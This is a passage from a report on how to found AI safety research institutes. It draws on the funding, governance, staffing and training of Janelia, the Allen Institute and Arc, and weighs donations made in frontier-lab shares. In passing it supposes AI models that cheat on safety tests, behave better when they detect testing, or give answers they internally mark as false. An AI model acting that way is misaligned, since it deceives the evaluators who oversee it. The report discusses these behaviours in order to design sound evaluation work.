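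An AI safety founder has to choose how much control to keep, and for how long. A private operating foundation is the realistic legal form if one donor is paying, but a public charity is better if the institute has broad support from the start. The founder of an interpretability institute with an unusual way of working could reasonably keep control for the first five years, provided the bylaws set a date for handing it to an independent board. An evaluation institute should have an independent board from the first day, because nobody will trust its verdict on a company's model if a shareholder in that company can dismiss the director. Either way, the bylaws should require a board vote and a fixed notice period before anyone can end a programme early.

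## Securing the money beyond the founder

A notice period in the bylaws offers little protection if the institute runs out of money first. Janelia draws on HHMI's endowment, the Allen Institute on Paul Allen's gifts and then his estate, and Arc on pledges from about a dozen donors.

### Runway and endowment

An institute's runway is the number of years it can operate on money already pledged. Arc's donors pledged more than $650 million, according to Business Wire, and Arc spent $82.8 million in 2024. At that rate, $650 million would last about 7.9 years, roughly one Core Investigator's term.

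The money would run out sooner if Arc's spending grew. If spending rose 10 percent a year from the 2024 level, $650 million would last about six years, and at 20 percent it would last about five. Arc grew much faster than that between 2022 and 2024, and by the end of 2024 it had already used some of the money. Investment returns would make the money last longer. If Arc had received the full sum at once and earned 5 percent a year above inflation on the unspent part, the money would have lasted about ten years. But the donors seem to be paying gradually, so they earn most of those returns themselves.

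Arc's 2024 budget was $82.8 million. Covering that each year with a 5 percent draw would take an endowment of about $1.66 billion. A 5 percent draw is commonly assumed to be sustainable, but this is a little optimistic, since the investments have to earn 5 percent on top of inflation for the endowment to keep its value. With a 4 percent draw, Arc would need $2.07 billion.

Arc spent $32.8 million in 2022, which an endowment of $656 million would cover indefinitely. Its donors had pledged almost exactly that much, so Arc could have stayed that size permanently if they had paid it all at the start. Arc chose to grow instead, and now has to keep raising money.

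| | Janelia | Allen Institute | Arc Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $130 million (between 2019 and 2022) | $270.7 million (2024) | $82.8 million (2024) |
| Endowment needed at a 5 percent draw | $2.6 billion | $5.4 billion | $1.66 billion |
| Main source of money | HHMI's net assets of $27.6 billion | The estate's fund, with $3.1 billion | $650 million in founding pledges, plus later gifts |
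| Who else uses that source | HHMI's university investigators and other programmes | The fund's other grantees | Nobody, but the pledges run out |

Janelia looks by far the safest financially, because its yearly cost is about half a percent of HHMI's net assets and a bad year on the stock market wouldn't close it. But Janelia has no endowment of its own. HHMI decides each year what to spend there, and in 2026 it closed both research areas, though not the campus, for reasons unrelated to a shortage of money.

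### Arc's later donors

In 2025 Arc won a grant for the Virtual Cell Initiative from the Audacious Project, a scheme run by the conference organisation TED in which many donors jointly fund large projects. The donors committed $1.03 billion to that year's grantees, but Arc did not announce its share. Silvana Konermann called the initiative "beyond the scale that a single donor could support". That is doubtful, because Biohub, the biology institute that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund, committed $500 million to a similar effort in April 2026.

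The new grant is also less flexible than the founding pledges because it pays for a particular project. Arc chose the project, so the restriction is a milder problem than the one its founders saw in government grants. Still, when the grant ends, Arc will have to pay the project's staff from its general funds, find another donor or let them go.

Arc could easily cut some of its other costs by making no new awards. It gives Innovation Investigators $1 million over five years, according to Wikipedia, and its Ignite Awards give university researchers $100,000 for one year. Funding for Core Investigators would be much harder to cut, because their labs can have up to 20 people and Arc has promised them eight years of support. An institute's runway should therefore be compared with its longest funding promise, and for Arc the two are about equal.

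### The Allen Institute after Paul Allen

Paul Allen funded the Allen Institute in instalments. By 2016 he had given $500 million, according to GeekWire, so he had apparently paid everything he promised in 2012. Each large gift covered only a few years, after which the staff had to show him results and persuade him to continue. That gave Allen a good check on the institute, but it also meant that his death could have left it with almost nothing.

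Paul Allen's four-year commitment of 2012 had ended by the time he died in 2018. The Allen Institute survived because he had left instructions for his estate. The proceeds were to go to philanthropy, and the Fund for Science and Technology's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that he directed the formation of the fund and chose its fields: bioscience, the environment and AI.

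Carrying out those instructions was slow. The fund dates from 2022 and launched publicly in August 2025, nearly seven years after Allen's death, with plans to give at least $500 million over four years. Halverson's *Paul Allen estate-backed fund launches with $500M in science grants* lists four Seattle institutions as the first grantees, not including the Allen Institute. By September 2026, however, the fund was the institute's main supporter. The estate presumably paid most of the institute's bills in between.

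The fund's $3.1 billion can't support the institute by itself forever. A 5 percent draw would provide $155 million a year, 57 percent of what the institute spent in 2024, and the fund has other grantees. The fund may become much larger, because Jody Allen is selling her brother's assets, including the Seattle Seahawks football team and the Portland Trail Blazers basketball team. GeekWire reported that a large part of the proceeds should go to the fund's work in science and technology. The institute's long-term budget therefore depends partly on how much the two teams sell for.

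### From brain maps to treatments

The institute's $400 million gene therapy effort is called the Brain Health accelerator. The Fund for Science and Technology is giving $200 million from Allen's estate. The other half comes from outside the estate, with $100 million from the family of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the rest from Amazon Web Services, the patient group EverythingALS and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research.

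The commitment runs for 14 years, much longer than any of Allen's own gifts, but it averages only about $29 million a year. The accelerator started with nearly 60 people and is expected to grow to 200. At that size it would have about $143,000 per person each year for salaries, laboratories and eventually clinical trials, which is almost certainly too little. Ed Lein, who leads the accelerator, expects the funding to grow as more partners join. If they don't, the institute will have to stay smaller or finish sooner.

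The institute presents the accelerator as a continuation of its earlier work. In *We finally know enough about how the brain breaks*, Hamilton (2026) reports the institute's argument that scientists now understand the brain well enough to start repairing it. The two are connected, because the brain maps show which genetic switches turn genes on in each type of cell, and researchers can use those switches to design a therapy that acts only on the cells a disease affects. The institute still has a Brain Science accelerator for mapping. In September 2026 it announced another accelerator, AI BioDesign, with the University of Washington and the Fred Hutch Cancer Center. AI BioDesign will produce open datasets and models, much as the earlier programmes did.

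But Lein told GeekWire, "We haven't done this before", and called all the earlier work descriptive. The mouse atlas was a success once it was complete and other scientists could use it, whereas a therapy has to work in patients, and most experimental therapies fail. The accelerator hopes to reach a clinical trial within five years, which will require experts in drug safety and regulation as well as in brain cells.

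This is a change of purpose, though the earlier work made it possible. It is harder to say whether Allen would have approved. Lein says Allen hoped the institute would eventually affect human health, but Lein runs the programme that this account helps to justify. Jody Allen is probably a better judge of her brother's wishes than anyone else. Another founder may not leave behind someone who knows their wishes and has the authority to act on them. A donor who funds an evaluation institute and doesn't want it to start building AI models after her death should put that in writing.

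Federal grants have a supporting role at the Allen Institute. Lein said philanthropy builds the research infrastructure and federal grants help run it at scale. He thought the institute could manage without the NIH but "can't do as much without them". The tax filings don't show how much this money matters, because the form counts both government grants and private gifts as contributions.

Janelia takes no government grants, so changes in federal policy have little direct effect on it. Halverson reported in 2025 that a proposed budget would cut the NIH by roughly 40 percent. A cut of that size would be disastrous for an institute that paid its core staff from grants, but much less harmful to one that used grants to expand projects it could already afford.

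### Donors who change their minds

Allen can no longer change the wishes that bind his fund, but Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Chan, a doctor, are still deciding what they want. They launched the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015 to support education, local communities and science. It narrowed its focus to science in 2024, according to Redwood City Pulse (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg, Priscilla Chan shift philanthropy focus* (Ortutay, 2025) describes a further move towards using AI to speed up science.

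Fortune (2026) reported that the Initiative cut about 70 jobs, or 8 percent of its staff, at the start of 2026. According to Redwood City Pulse, the cuts fell on software engineers, AI engineers and data scientists, even though the Initiative was moving towards AI. The couple had meanwhile recruited a separate team of AI researchers for Biohub. Technical skills evidently didn't protect people working in a part of the organisation that the donors no longer considered central.

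Biohub benefited from the same decision. Zuckerberg and Chan gave it a large computing cluster and made the rest of the Initiative its "infrastructure and support". In October 2026, Biohub announced that partners had brought its $500 million data project to $1.8 billion. But Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) shows that more than $500 million of this is what the NIH had already spent on existing datasets. That leaves about $1.3 billion for new work, part of which is computing and measurements that the Department of Energy will provide. Founders adding up their own pledges should count only the money they can use to pay staff.

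### Wealth in frontier-lab shares

Many potential donors to AI safety hold shares in a single company. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company's listing document describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The founders have not decided who will get the money or when. Employees have pledged perhaps another $23 billion in shares, and the company adds one or three shares for each one they give.

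Most of these donors can't sell their shares yet. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains that a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing, binds most holders for up to 180 days and the co-founders for up to 365. Some shares can be sold earlier. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, they may put them into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

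Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold about $280 million of shares at the listing, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Before tax, one founder's proceeds would cover Arc's 2024 budget for more than three years. Their combined proceeds of nearly $2 billion would be more than enough to endow Arc at its 2024 size. A co-founder could therefore start a research campus now, without waiting for the lock-up to end.

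Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, but this is an uncertain source for an interpretability institute. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its examples of what the fund might do are large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. An outside institute could still apply for a donation as a nonprofit, but it shouldn't assume that a company with its own interpretability team will want to pay for a second.

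Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reported the drop five days later. The shares went as low as $73.85 that week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

If a donor had promised 10 million shares to an institute of Arc's size, they would have covered 13.5 years of Arc's 2024 budget at the opening price, 8.9 years at the low and 12.9 years on 30 November, all in less than two weeks. An institute can't plan eight-year contracts around a gift whose value changes that much so quickly.

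The share price may also be pushed down just when donors are free to sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists four batches of 303 million to 353 million shares each that leave the lock-up between 15 December and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow soon after the company reports its annual results. Many holders won't sell, and investors have known the dates from the start, so the price may already reflect them. But a donor who plans to sell in spring will be selling alongside thousands of colleagues.

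### Testing the company that made the donors rich

The conflict of interest would remain after lock-ups end, even if prices settle. For example, an evaluation institute might spend $50 million a year and hold $1 billion in Anthropic shares. If it published a finding that Anthropic's newest model cheats on safety tests, and the share price fell 5 percent as a result, the institute would lose the equivalent of a full year's budget.

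Most test results would not move the price much, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a mild report reflected a safe model or a cautious institute, and the staff might not be sure themselves. The shares could also bias the institute against other companies, since a harsh report on OpenAI might help Anthropic. And if the institute sold its shares after finding a serious flaw but before publishing it, the sale could count as insider trading.

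Donors have a conflict even if the institute holds no shares. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. The nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Anthropic's co-founders would keep an interest in the company even after giving away nearly all their shares. Sataua reported that they together control just over half of the shareholder votes on most matters, and that each can keep a say in how those votes are cast with only 2 percent of their original shares.

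The conflict of interest is weaker for an interpretability institute, because a catalogue of the patterns inside an openly available model is unlikely to affect anyone's share price, and other researchers can check it. The conflict becomes serious when the institute uses its methods to judge whether a particular company's model is safe.

Refusing all money from people with frontier-lab shares would be the cleanest solution, but they are among the few people who are both rich enough to fund a campus and worried enough about AI to want one. Realistically, most founders will need to work out how to take the money safely.

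### Making the money safer

The simplest protection is to sell donated shares on the day they arrive and buy a broad mix of investments. This can mean missing large gains. An institute that sold at the closing price of $81.91 on 24 November would have missed a 30 percent rise over the following week. But avoiding a loss matters more, because a 30 percent loss may force an institute to break promises to its current staff, while a 30 percent gain lets it hire more people. In a recent example, shares in the AI chip company Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it listed, according to The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Selling also removes the institute's financial stake in its own findings. The tax is small, since a private operating foundation would owe at most about $14 million on a gift of $1 billion in shares.

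Paying in advance protects the institute more than selling assets early does, because it also guards against the donor dying, changing her mind or getting angry at a report. But she can then no longer stop an institute that is doing badly, as Paul Allen could by withholding his next gift. As a compromise, she could pay for five years at the start and decide by the end of the third whether to pay for another five. She would keep some control, and the staff would always have at least two years' notice.

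Having several donors helps only if their fortunes don't rise and fall together. Arc's founding donors made their money in payments, cryptocurrency, social media, venture capital and trading, all of which could suffer in the same technology crash. Ten donors who work at Anthropic would be even less diversified, because their jobs and their shares depend on the same company. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, learned the risks of concentrated funding from Sam Bankman-Fried, a major backer who went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency business. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that the movement has since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. An evaluation institute could limit how much of its budget comes from people with a stake in any one lab.

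Donors should also have no say in which models the institute tests, what its reports conclude or when they come out, and they should not see results before the public does. These rules cost nothing, and an evaluation institute without them will struggle to be believed. But they are weak on their own, because a director who needs another gift next year can guess which findings the donor would like and may be influenced by that. The rules work much better once the institute already has the money.

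The founder still has to choose between building an endowment and spending the money within a fixed period. A gift of $1 billion could pay for $50 million of research a year indefinitely, or about $130 million a year for ten years if the unspent part earned 5 percent. If she wants interpretability research to affect how companies build AI in the next decade, she should probably spend the money over that decade and tell recruits so. If she funds an evaluation service, which has no natural end, she should aim for an endowment that holds no frontier-lab shares. In both cases she should start at a size that cash in hand can support for at least five years, and expand later as pledges are paid.

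## Staffing: small labs led by principal investigators or large teams of staff scientists

The founder of a research campus must decide who will choose what the staff work on. In a small lab the principal investigator chooses, while in a project team a manager does, usually after a committee has agreed on the product. Janelia began with labs and added teams later, the Allen Institute has relied mainly on teams, and Arc planned for both from the start.

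### Janelia's small labs

Janelia originally capped labs at six people for group leaders and two for more junior fellows. HHMI kept the groups small so that their leaders would keep doing experiments themselves. Weir reported in *Janelia Farm staffing up* that HHMI picked its first seven leaders from more than 300 applicants and gave them initial terms of six years.

Janelia now gives new group leaders fewer people. It offers them a term of up to ten years, with a review after five, and pays for two scientists in the first half of the term and four in the second. Rubin and O'Shea think a leader with two people at Janelia can do as much as one with five at a university, because she has no grants to write and can hand work to shared facilities that build instruments, write software, breed animals and run electron microscopes. This estimate comes from the people in charge of the system, and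 the ratio must vary a lot between labs, since a theorist gains very little from a machine shop.

In 2019, Janelia's 41 labs had 190 members besides their group leaders, fewer than five per lab. Half were postdocs, 40 percent were scientific staff and 10 percent were PhD students. Janelia had more than 350 scientists altogether, so about a third worked outside the labs, in project teams and shared facilities staffed almost entirely by staff scientists. Three-quarters of the researchers with six-figure salaries were not group leaders.

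The five-year review fits poorly with the long-term work Janelia wants. Rubin told Weir that it might take five years to know whether a project was going in the right direction and ten to know whether it had accomplished anything. Reviewers therefore have to judge many leaders before there are results, which is harder than counting papers. A leader nervous about the review can choose a problem that will look finished by year five, but Janelia was set up to avoid that kind of choice.

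### How GCaMP moved from a lab to a team

GCaMP is a sensor of nerve cell activity that combines a green fluorescent protein with one that binds calcium. When the cell fires, calcium rushes in and the sensor changes shape and glows more brightly, which a microscope detects. Researchers in Japan made the first version, which was too insensitive for most work in living animals.

Much of Janelia's early work on GCaMP sensors took place in the lab of Loren Looger, a protein engineer who became a group leader in 2006. Lin Tian, then a postdoc in his lab, led the development of GCaMP3, a much better version. Looger was well placed for this work because he worked with some 20 other groups on campus, according to Janelia's *An Outsider's Perspective*, many of which studied the brains in which the sensors had to work.

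A small lab suits this stage because nobody yet knows which idea is worth pursuing, and a lab of four can drop a bad one quickly without disrupting anyone else's schedule. In the Simons Foundation's *Neuroscience in a Global Era* (2016), the neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall argues that small teams are more flexible and creative, and that they may be better at working out an initial idea and testing it.

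The next stage was much more repetitive, and Janelia gave it to a project team called GENIE. To improve a sensor, researchers change one of its amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, and test the variant in living nerve cells. They do this hundreds of times and then combine the best changes. The next major version, GCaMP6, was based on nearly 500 mutations, and the team combined as many as 11 of them in a single sensor, according to Janelia's *Genetically-Encoded Neuronal Indicator and Effector (GENIE) Project* (2015).

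Between December 2010 and October 2015, GENIE increased the number of variants it could test from about one a day to 4.5 by bringing in a liquid-handling robot, switching from 24-well to 96-well plates, and finding a faster way to get genes into cells.

In 2015, the materials cost about $30 to make a variant and $6 to test it, so 500 variants would have cost roughly $18,000, which most labs could afford. But a small lab lacks someone who can spend more than a year repeating one procedure and making it faster. A postdoc would be unwise to take this on, because she needs papers of her own to get her next job.

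In 2015, GENIE's research staff consisted of a senior scientist, four research specialists and a technician. Two of the specialists worked on cloning, the step that produces new sensor variants. Looger and three other group leaders sat on the project's seven-member steering committee, so inventors and users of the sensors could influence the work without managing it. The plan assigned each product a percentage of the team's effort and set numerical targets, such as 1,000 new variants of a red sensor.

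The team also kept its people. Both cloning specialists, Jeremy Hasseman and Getahun Tsegaye, co-authored GENIE papers in 2013 and 2025, by which time Hasseman managed the team's screening. Tian moved to the University of California, Davis, where she used GCaMP to study cells from a model of Down syndrome and invented sensors for dopamine and serotonin, as Stories of WiN's *Dr. Lin Tian* (2024) recounts. Science needs both kinds of career, but university labs are much better at producing careers like Tian's than ones like Hasseman's and Tsegaye's.

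GENIE has since repeated the process with other sensors. Looger and his colleague Jonathan Marvin built a prototype that detects GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells, but researchers who tried it had mixed results. GENIE screened nearly 4,000 variants to produce a faster and more sensitive version. It screened more than 9,000 for a glutamate sensor, working with inventors who had by then left Janelia for the Allen Institute. Glenn Turner, GENIE's director, says in Janelia's *Unleashing the GENIE* (2025) that many sensors "kind of die" between a promising prototype and a working tool, and describes these projects as "at the scale of a team, not the scale of a person".

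It is hard to say how much time GENIE saved, because Turner is describing his own team in Janelia's publicity and nobody tried to develop GCaMP6 without a team. University labs had been improving similar sensors for years before GENIE existed, but the number of variants is good evidence that the team did something those labs would have struggled to do. It is weaker evidence for putting the inventors on the same campus, since one of the two starting points for GENIE's red sensors came from a lab at the University of Alberta.

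### Teams at the Allen Institute

The Allen Institute began with the kind of work GENIE ended up doing, which was repeating a known technique many times. Before the mouse atlas team could work at full speed, it had to write standard procedures for slicing and staining tissue, set up robots and build its own software. "The first 10 percent was the hardest," Allan Jones told Xconomy. He also remembered two frightening moments in the rush to meet a December 2004 deadline, when a hard disk failed and when the software developers caught flu. When a programmer is sick on a production line like this, everyone who depends on the software has to wait, whereas in a university the illness holds up only one lab's paper.

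By 2016 the Allen Institute's brain science division had 310 staff and a budget of $75 million. In *Big Science, Team Science & Open Science to Understand Mouse Cortex* (2016), Christof Koch, then the division's president, described its culture as between a university's and a biotech startup's, with a handful of large projects that needed close work across disciplines. About 100 researchers contributed to one project, the Allen Brain Observatory, which records the activity of nerve cells in mice.

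The Allen Institute's brain science division relies on specialists. It set up separate pipelines to measure the shape of brain cells, their electrical behaviour and which genes they use, as Koch explained in *Big Science, Team Science, Open Science, In the Service of Neuroscience*. An expert in electrical recording can do that all year without having to learn gene sequencing, write grant proposals or supervise students. The institute also has engineers who build custom robots and instruments for several of its accelerators, according to its *Meet the SIPE team*. Few individual labs would have enough work for such a team.

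Koch and Jones argued in 2016 that a gifted professor working in isolation with a student and a postdoc would never master anything as complicated as the brain. This is probably true, but few good labs work in isolation, and Janelia's were designed to collaborate. The comparison also omits the main drawback of a large team, the difficulty of changing direction. If a pipeline has taken a year to build and 100 people depend on it, a manager needs a very good reason to stop it, even if the question it was built to answer has become less interesting.

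### Arc's labs and Technology Centers

An Arc Core Investigator's lab can have up to 20 people, ten times as many as a new Janelia group leader's. Rubin thought that once a group reached 20, its members would stop having much to do with anyone outside it. Arc seems to be relying on its Technology Centers, rather than small labs, to get people to work together.

Arc has more than 400 people, but its 14 labs can hold only 280, so well over a hundred must work elsewhere, many of them presumably in the five Technology Centers. These cover lab-grown models of human tissue, genome engineering, animal models, large-scale molecular measurement and computing. Arc promised the centers' staff long-term careers and pay competitive with biotech and technology companies.

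Arc originally wanted the centres to develop important technologies and distribute them within the institute. Their newer role as hubs for Arc's two initiatives could cause friction, because a centre with its own goals has less time to help Core Investigators with experiments, and someone has to decide whose work comes first. Janelia largely avoids this problem because its shared facilities serve the labs, while separate project teams make their own products.

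| | Janelia | Allen Institute | Arc Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the work | Group leaders; a steering committee for a project team | Managers of large projects | Core Investigators; managers in the Technology Centers |
| Size of a group | Two paid scientists at first, four after five years; six research staff in GENIE (2015) | About 100 researchers on one project (2016) | Up to 20 in a lab |
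| Length of appointment | Up to ten years for new group leaders, with a review at five | Three-year contracts at the start in 2003 | Eight years, renewable, for Core Investigators |
| Who does large-scale work | Project teams | Most of the institute | Technology Centers |

### Who gets the credit

In biology, the first name on a paper usually belongs to the person who did most of the work and the last to the head of the lab. Everyone listed in between gets much less credit, and on a large project that is nearly everyone. Xconomy reported in 2012 that this was causing trouble at the Allen Institute, because academic scientists often enjoyed exploring their own ideas and winning recognition for their publications, while Jones had to find excellent people who were willing to be team players.

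The Allen Institute's remedy is to spread credit widely. GeekWire reported that Koch and Jones recommended "maximal sharing of both responsibilities and credit". Hongkui Zeng, a longtime leader of brain research at the institute, told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that its papers list many technicians and managers as authors even when a few people did most of the work. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, objects to what he calls "decor authorship". People who gave useful feedback or helped edit figures, for example, could go in the acknowledgements instead.

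Movshon has a point, because a hiring committee learns little from a name in a list of 80. But a technician who has run the recording equipment for a year has done far more than comment on a draft, and leaving her out would be unfair. A short statement of what each person did would help her more than a place in the list or a line of thanks. Young scientists on large projects lose prominence, but in return they can analyse data they could never have collected alone.

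Janelia's managers try to reward collaboration by considering scientists' contributions to other people's work when hiring, reviewing and funding them. Two of GENIE's 2025 papers also list the team as an author alongside individual members. This lets the team build a reputation that lasts after people leave.

Rubin and O'Shea recognized that these rewards have a limit, because nearly all Janelia scientists eventually take jobs elsewhere, and other employers will look at their place in author lists. A postdoc who spends two years on somebody else's project may please her reviewers at Janelia but still hurt her chances of a university post. A staff scientist who expects to stay has much less to lose, which is a strong reason to give shared work to people with long-term jobs instead of asking trainees to be generous.

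Arc hopes that long appointments will make its investigators care less about quick papers and sole credit. It is too early to know whether they will, because the first terms end in 2029 at the earliest and investigators may become more conventional in their work as renewal approaches.

### Hiring for the culture, and hiring too fast

Rubin and O'Shea concluded that Janelia had to describe its culture explicitly and recruit only people who actively preferred it. They found that they generally couldn't change how recruits liked to work. This hiring policy ruled out many excellent scientists but let in some whom universities would have missed, including people from industry and "brilliant misfits" who would have been unlikely to thrive as professors.

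In interviews in 2024, people who worked at or knew several newer private institutes said that some had begun by hiring brilliant scientists who disagreed with the institute's approach. These hires tended to pursue their own projects, using money and staff that the institute wanted for other things, and their colleagues then started to doubt the approach too. The interviewees advised hiring carefully and parting quickly with people who don't fit.

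This advice is easy to abuse. A director can describe anyone who disagrees with her as a poor fit, and most of the people giving the advice were insiders, who had presumably fitted in. An AI evaluation institute in particular needs staff who will tell its leaders that their favourite test is worthless. It would be safer to select for how people work, such as whether they are happy to share credit and maintain other people's software, and to ignore their opinions about AI.

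Fast growth makes the problem worse. Several people interviewed in 2024 knew of research organisations that had started with a clear vision, hired about a hundred people within a few months and then split into separate cultures. New institutes are especially prone to this because donors often give them a huge sum at the start. Janelia planned to add about four group leaders and four fellows a year. It opened with 11 group leader posts filled and had 41 labs 13 years later.

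Arc has grown much faster. Even if everyone who worked there in 2022 has stayed, newcomers outnumber them by about seven to one. Most people there must have learned how the place works from others who had recently arrived, though that doesn't mean Arc's culture has suffered. Janelia will run a similar risk if its fish project grows as planned.

Teams can probably absorb new people more easily than labs can. Jones's staff had written down how to slice and stain a mouse brain, so a new technician could follow the procedure. Running a lab requires choosing good problems and knowing when to abandon them, and nobody can write a procedure for that. Growth still made it harder for people at the Allen Institute to work together, because by 2012 it occupied three buildings.

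### Drift and paid departures

Rubin and O'Shea reported a "slow, steady drift" towards convention at Janelia despite its careful hiring. According to Janelia, Rubin was already asking "How do we get out of our comfort zone?" when the campus was about ten years old. The drift is understandable, because scientists who will need another job have good reason to behave as their next employer would like, even if their current employer tells them otherwise.

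Janelia's main remedy, closing whole fields on a schedule, would force many people to leave, so it had to offer them acceptable terms for leaving. Rubin and O'Shea described these terms in 2019. Group leaders hired early in their careers could compete after ten years for a "transfer ticket" to keep HHMI's support as investigators at another institution. Those who did not pass the ten-year review would get two years of funding, worth about $1.5 million. Senior group leaders, who were to make up about a third of the total, had seven-year terms that HHMI could renew once. If they did not win a ticket, they would get roughly three times their annual budget.

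These payments make leaving easier, partly because a university is more likely to hire someone who arrives with her own money. They also let HHMI decide that a field no longer needs Janelia without suggesting that the people in it are bad scientists. And they are affordable, since if four early-career leaders a year left with $1.5 million each, the cost would be $6 million, less than 5 percent of Janelia's $130 million budget.

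The closures of 2026 tested the idea under worse conditions, because people had to leave long before they expected to. Two scientists losing their places told McMurray they felt betrayed. One, a group leader, said, "All promises of long-term stability have been broken," and the other said, "I cannot trust HHMI anymore." Both asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation.

Two angry people may not speak for everyone, and three years' notice with an extra $1 million is generous by most standards. But Janelia had barred its scientists from outside funding, so they now have to compete with university scientists who have won early-career grants and published more papers. Money for the next lab doesn't make up for the missing grants and papers. Janelia could have narrowed the gap by letting junior leaders apply for one or two prestigious awards, though applying would have taken some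 of the time that its funding was supposed to save them.

The extra $1 million also goes to the investigators who run the labs. What happens to their postdocs and staff presumably depends on whether the lab can move to another institution and whether they are willing to go with it. No job at HHMI is permanent, so the staff scientists who give Janelia its continuity do not have tenure either.

Neither the Allen Institute nor Arc seems to advertise anything like Janelia's transfer ticket. They may need it less for their technical staff, because a good engineer can usually find work at a company. Arc's Core Investigators are in a better position than Janelia's group leaders because they may hold university posts at the same time, which could give them somewhere to go if they leave. Letting scientists keep such posts protects them at little expense to the institute, but they may then give it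 less of their attention.

### Labs and teams for AI research

The history of GCaMP suggests that staffing should depend on whether a task still needs a new idea or mainly needs people to apply an existing one many times. In interpretability, small labs should work on theory and on new ways to find out what a pattern inside a model does. A leader with two to four colleagues can try a method, see it fail and start again in the same week. She should still write code herself, because she will notice odd results that a manager would miss.

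Suppose such a lab finds a signal inside one model that appears when the model gives an answer it has internally marked as false. A detector based on that signal might work on trivia questions in English and fail on everything else. To make it dependable, people would have to try hundreds of variants on different models, languages and kinds of question, then combine the best ones. GENIE does very similar work, and a team of six might be enough to start. The inventor should advise the team, as Looger did, while working on new inventions.

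Cataloguing one model's internals requires an Allen-style team from the beginning. One group would record the patterns, another would test the effects of suppressing them, and a third would check the entries and run the database. Scientists who want to pursue whichever pattern looks most interesting would be unhappy in these jobs, so the institute should tell candidates this before hiring them.

Evaluation needs both kinds of staff, but in different proportions. Small labs can invent tests, such as a new way to check whether a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. Staff scientists should run the tests, maintain them and decide when to retire them. The inventor should not decide when to retire a test, because her reputation may depend on one that models have learned to beat. The staff also need credit for careful work with dull results. A report that a new model behaves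 much like the previous one may be useful to the public, but it will not help anyone become a professor, so the institute should publish it under the team's name and count it in staff reviews.

Either kind of institute will probably also want shared engineers. Arc's experience suggests deciding early whether they work for the labs or on the institute's own products, because a group that does both will disappoint either the labs or the institute.

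The founder has to choose whom to hire first. An interpretability institute can open with a few small labs and form a project team when outsiders start trying to use one of the labs' prototypes. An evaluation institute should hire its permanent team first and add a lab or two to supply new tests. In either case, the offer letters should state how the institute will judge shared work and what it will pay people if it ends its work in their field early.

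## Training researchers and working with universities

A campus can promise money in its offer letters to scientists who later have to leave, but they still have to find another employer. For biologists who want to keep running a lab, that employer is usually a university, which will look for grants, papers and teaching. The campuses free their scientists from some of this work, so the scientists may later lack experience that universities want.

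A campus that grants no degrees has PhD students only if a university sends them. It can hire staff scientists to do the students' work, and they stay longer. But it is harder to replace the way students spread the campus's methods when they leave for jobs in other labs.

### Janelia keeps its distance

Janelia is deliberately far from any major university because Rubin and O'Shea wanted to insulate it from the dominant academic culture. They used conferences and visitors to make up for the isolation, and this required a lot of building, including a 96-room guest house. By 2019, more than a quarter of the people who worked on the campus also lived there.

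By then, 23 students had earned PhDs from Cambridge, Chicago or Johns Hopkins for research done at Janelia. Another 12 graduate or medical students had visited for a year or more. Janelia's *Joint Graduate Program Alumni* lists 28 graduates between 2012 and 2023, or between two and three a year on a campus with about 40 labs.

Janelia's *Joint Graduate Programs* lists two current programmes, both with Johns Hopkins. In the neuroscience programme, students spend their first year at the university and then move to Janelia for their research. Each has a research mentor at Janelia and another at Johns Hopkins, who typically chairs the thesis committee. Students get a widely recognised degree, and Janelia doesn't have to run a graduate school.

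Postdocs are much more numerous, and Janelia works to make them employable. It offers six weeks of coaching for the "chalk talk", in which a job candidate explains her research plans at a board. It also runs a course on teaching, and pays up to $3,000 a year towards the costs of scientists whom other institutions invite to teach. Postdocs can't take outside money, but they can hold certain prestigious fellowships unpaid.

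Janelia reports that about 40 percent of its former postdocs have become professors or group leaders, compared with about 10 percent nationally. Other estimates of the national figure are closer to 15 percent, still far below Janelia's. But Janelia can choose among very strong applicants, many of whom would have done well anywhere, so a fairer comparison would be with postdocs in the university labs that HHMI funds. The figure is still good evidence that a few years away from a university don't ruin a young scientist's chances of returning to one. Arc and the Allen Institute don't seem to publish comparable figures.

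Some group leaders have also made the move successfully. Gwyneth Card ran a lab at Janelia for 12 years before going to Columbia University in 2022. Janelia (2022) reported that she and another departing group leader, Tzumin Lee, had become HHMI investigators. They left with HHMI's continued support, so their success is weak evidence about the prospects of someone who leaves without it.

### Arc shares its scientists with universities

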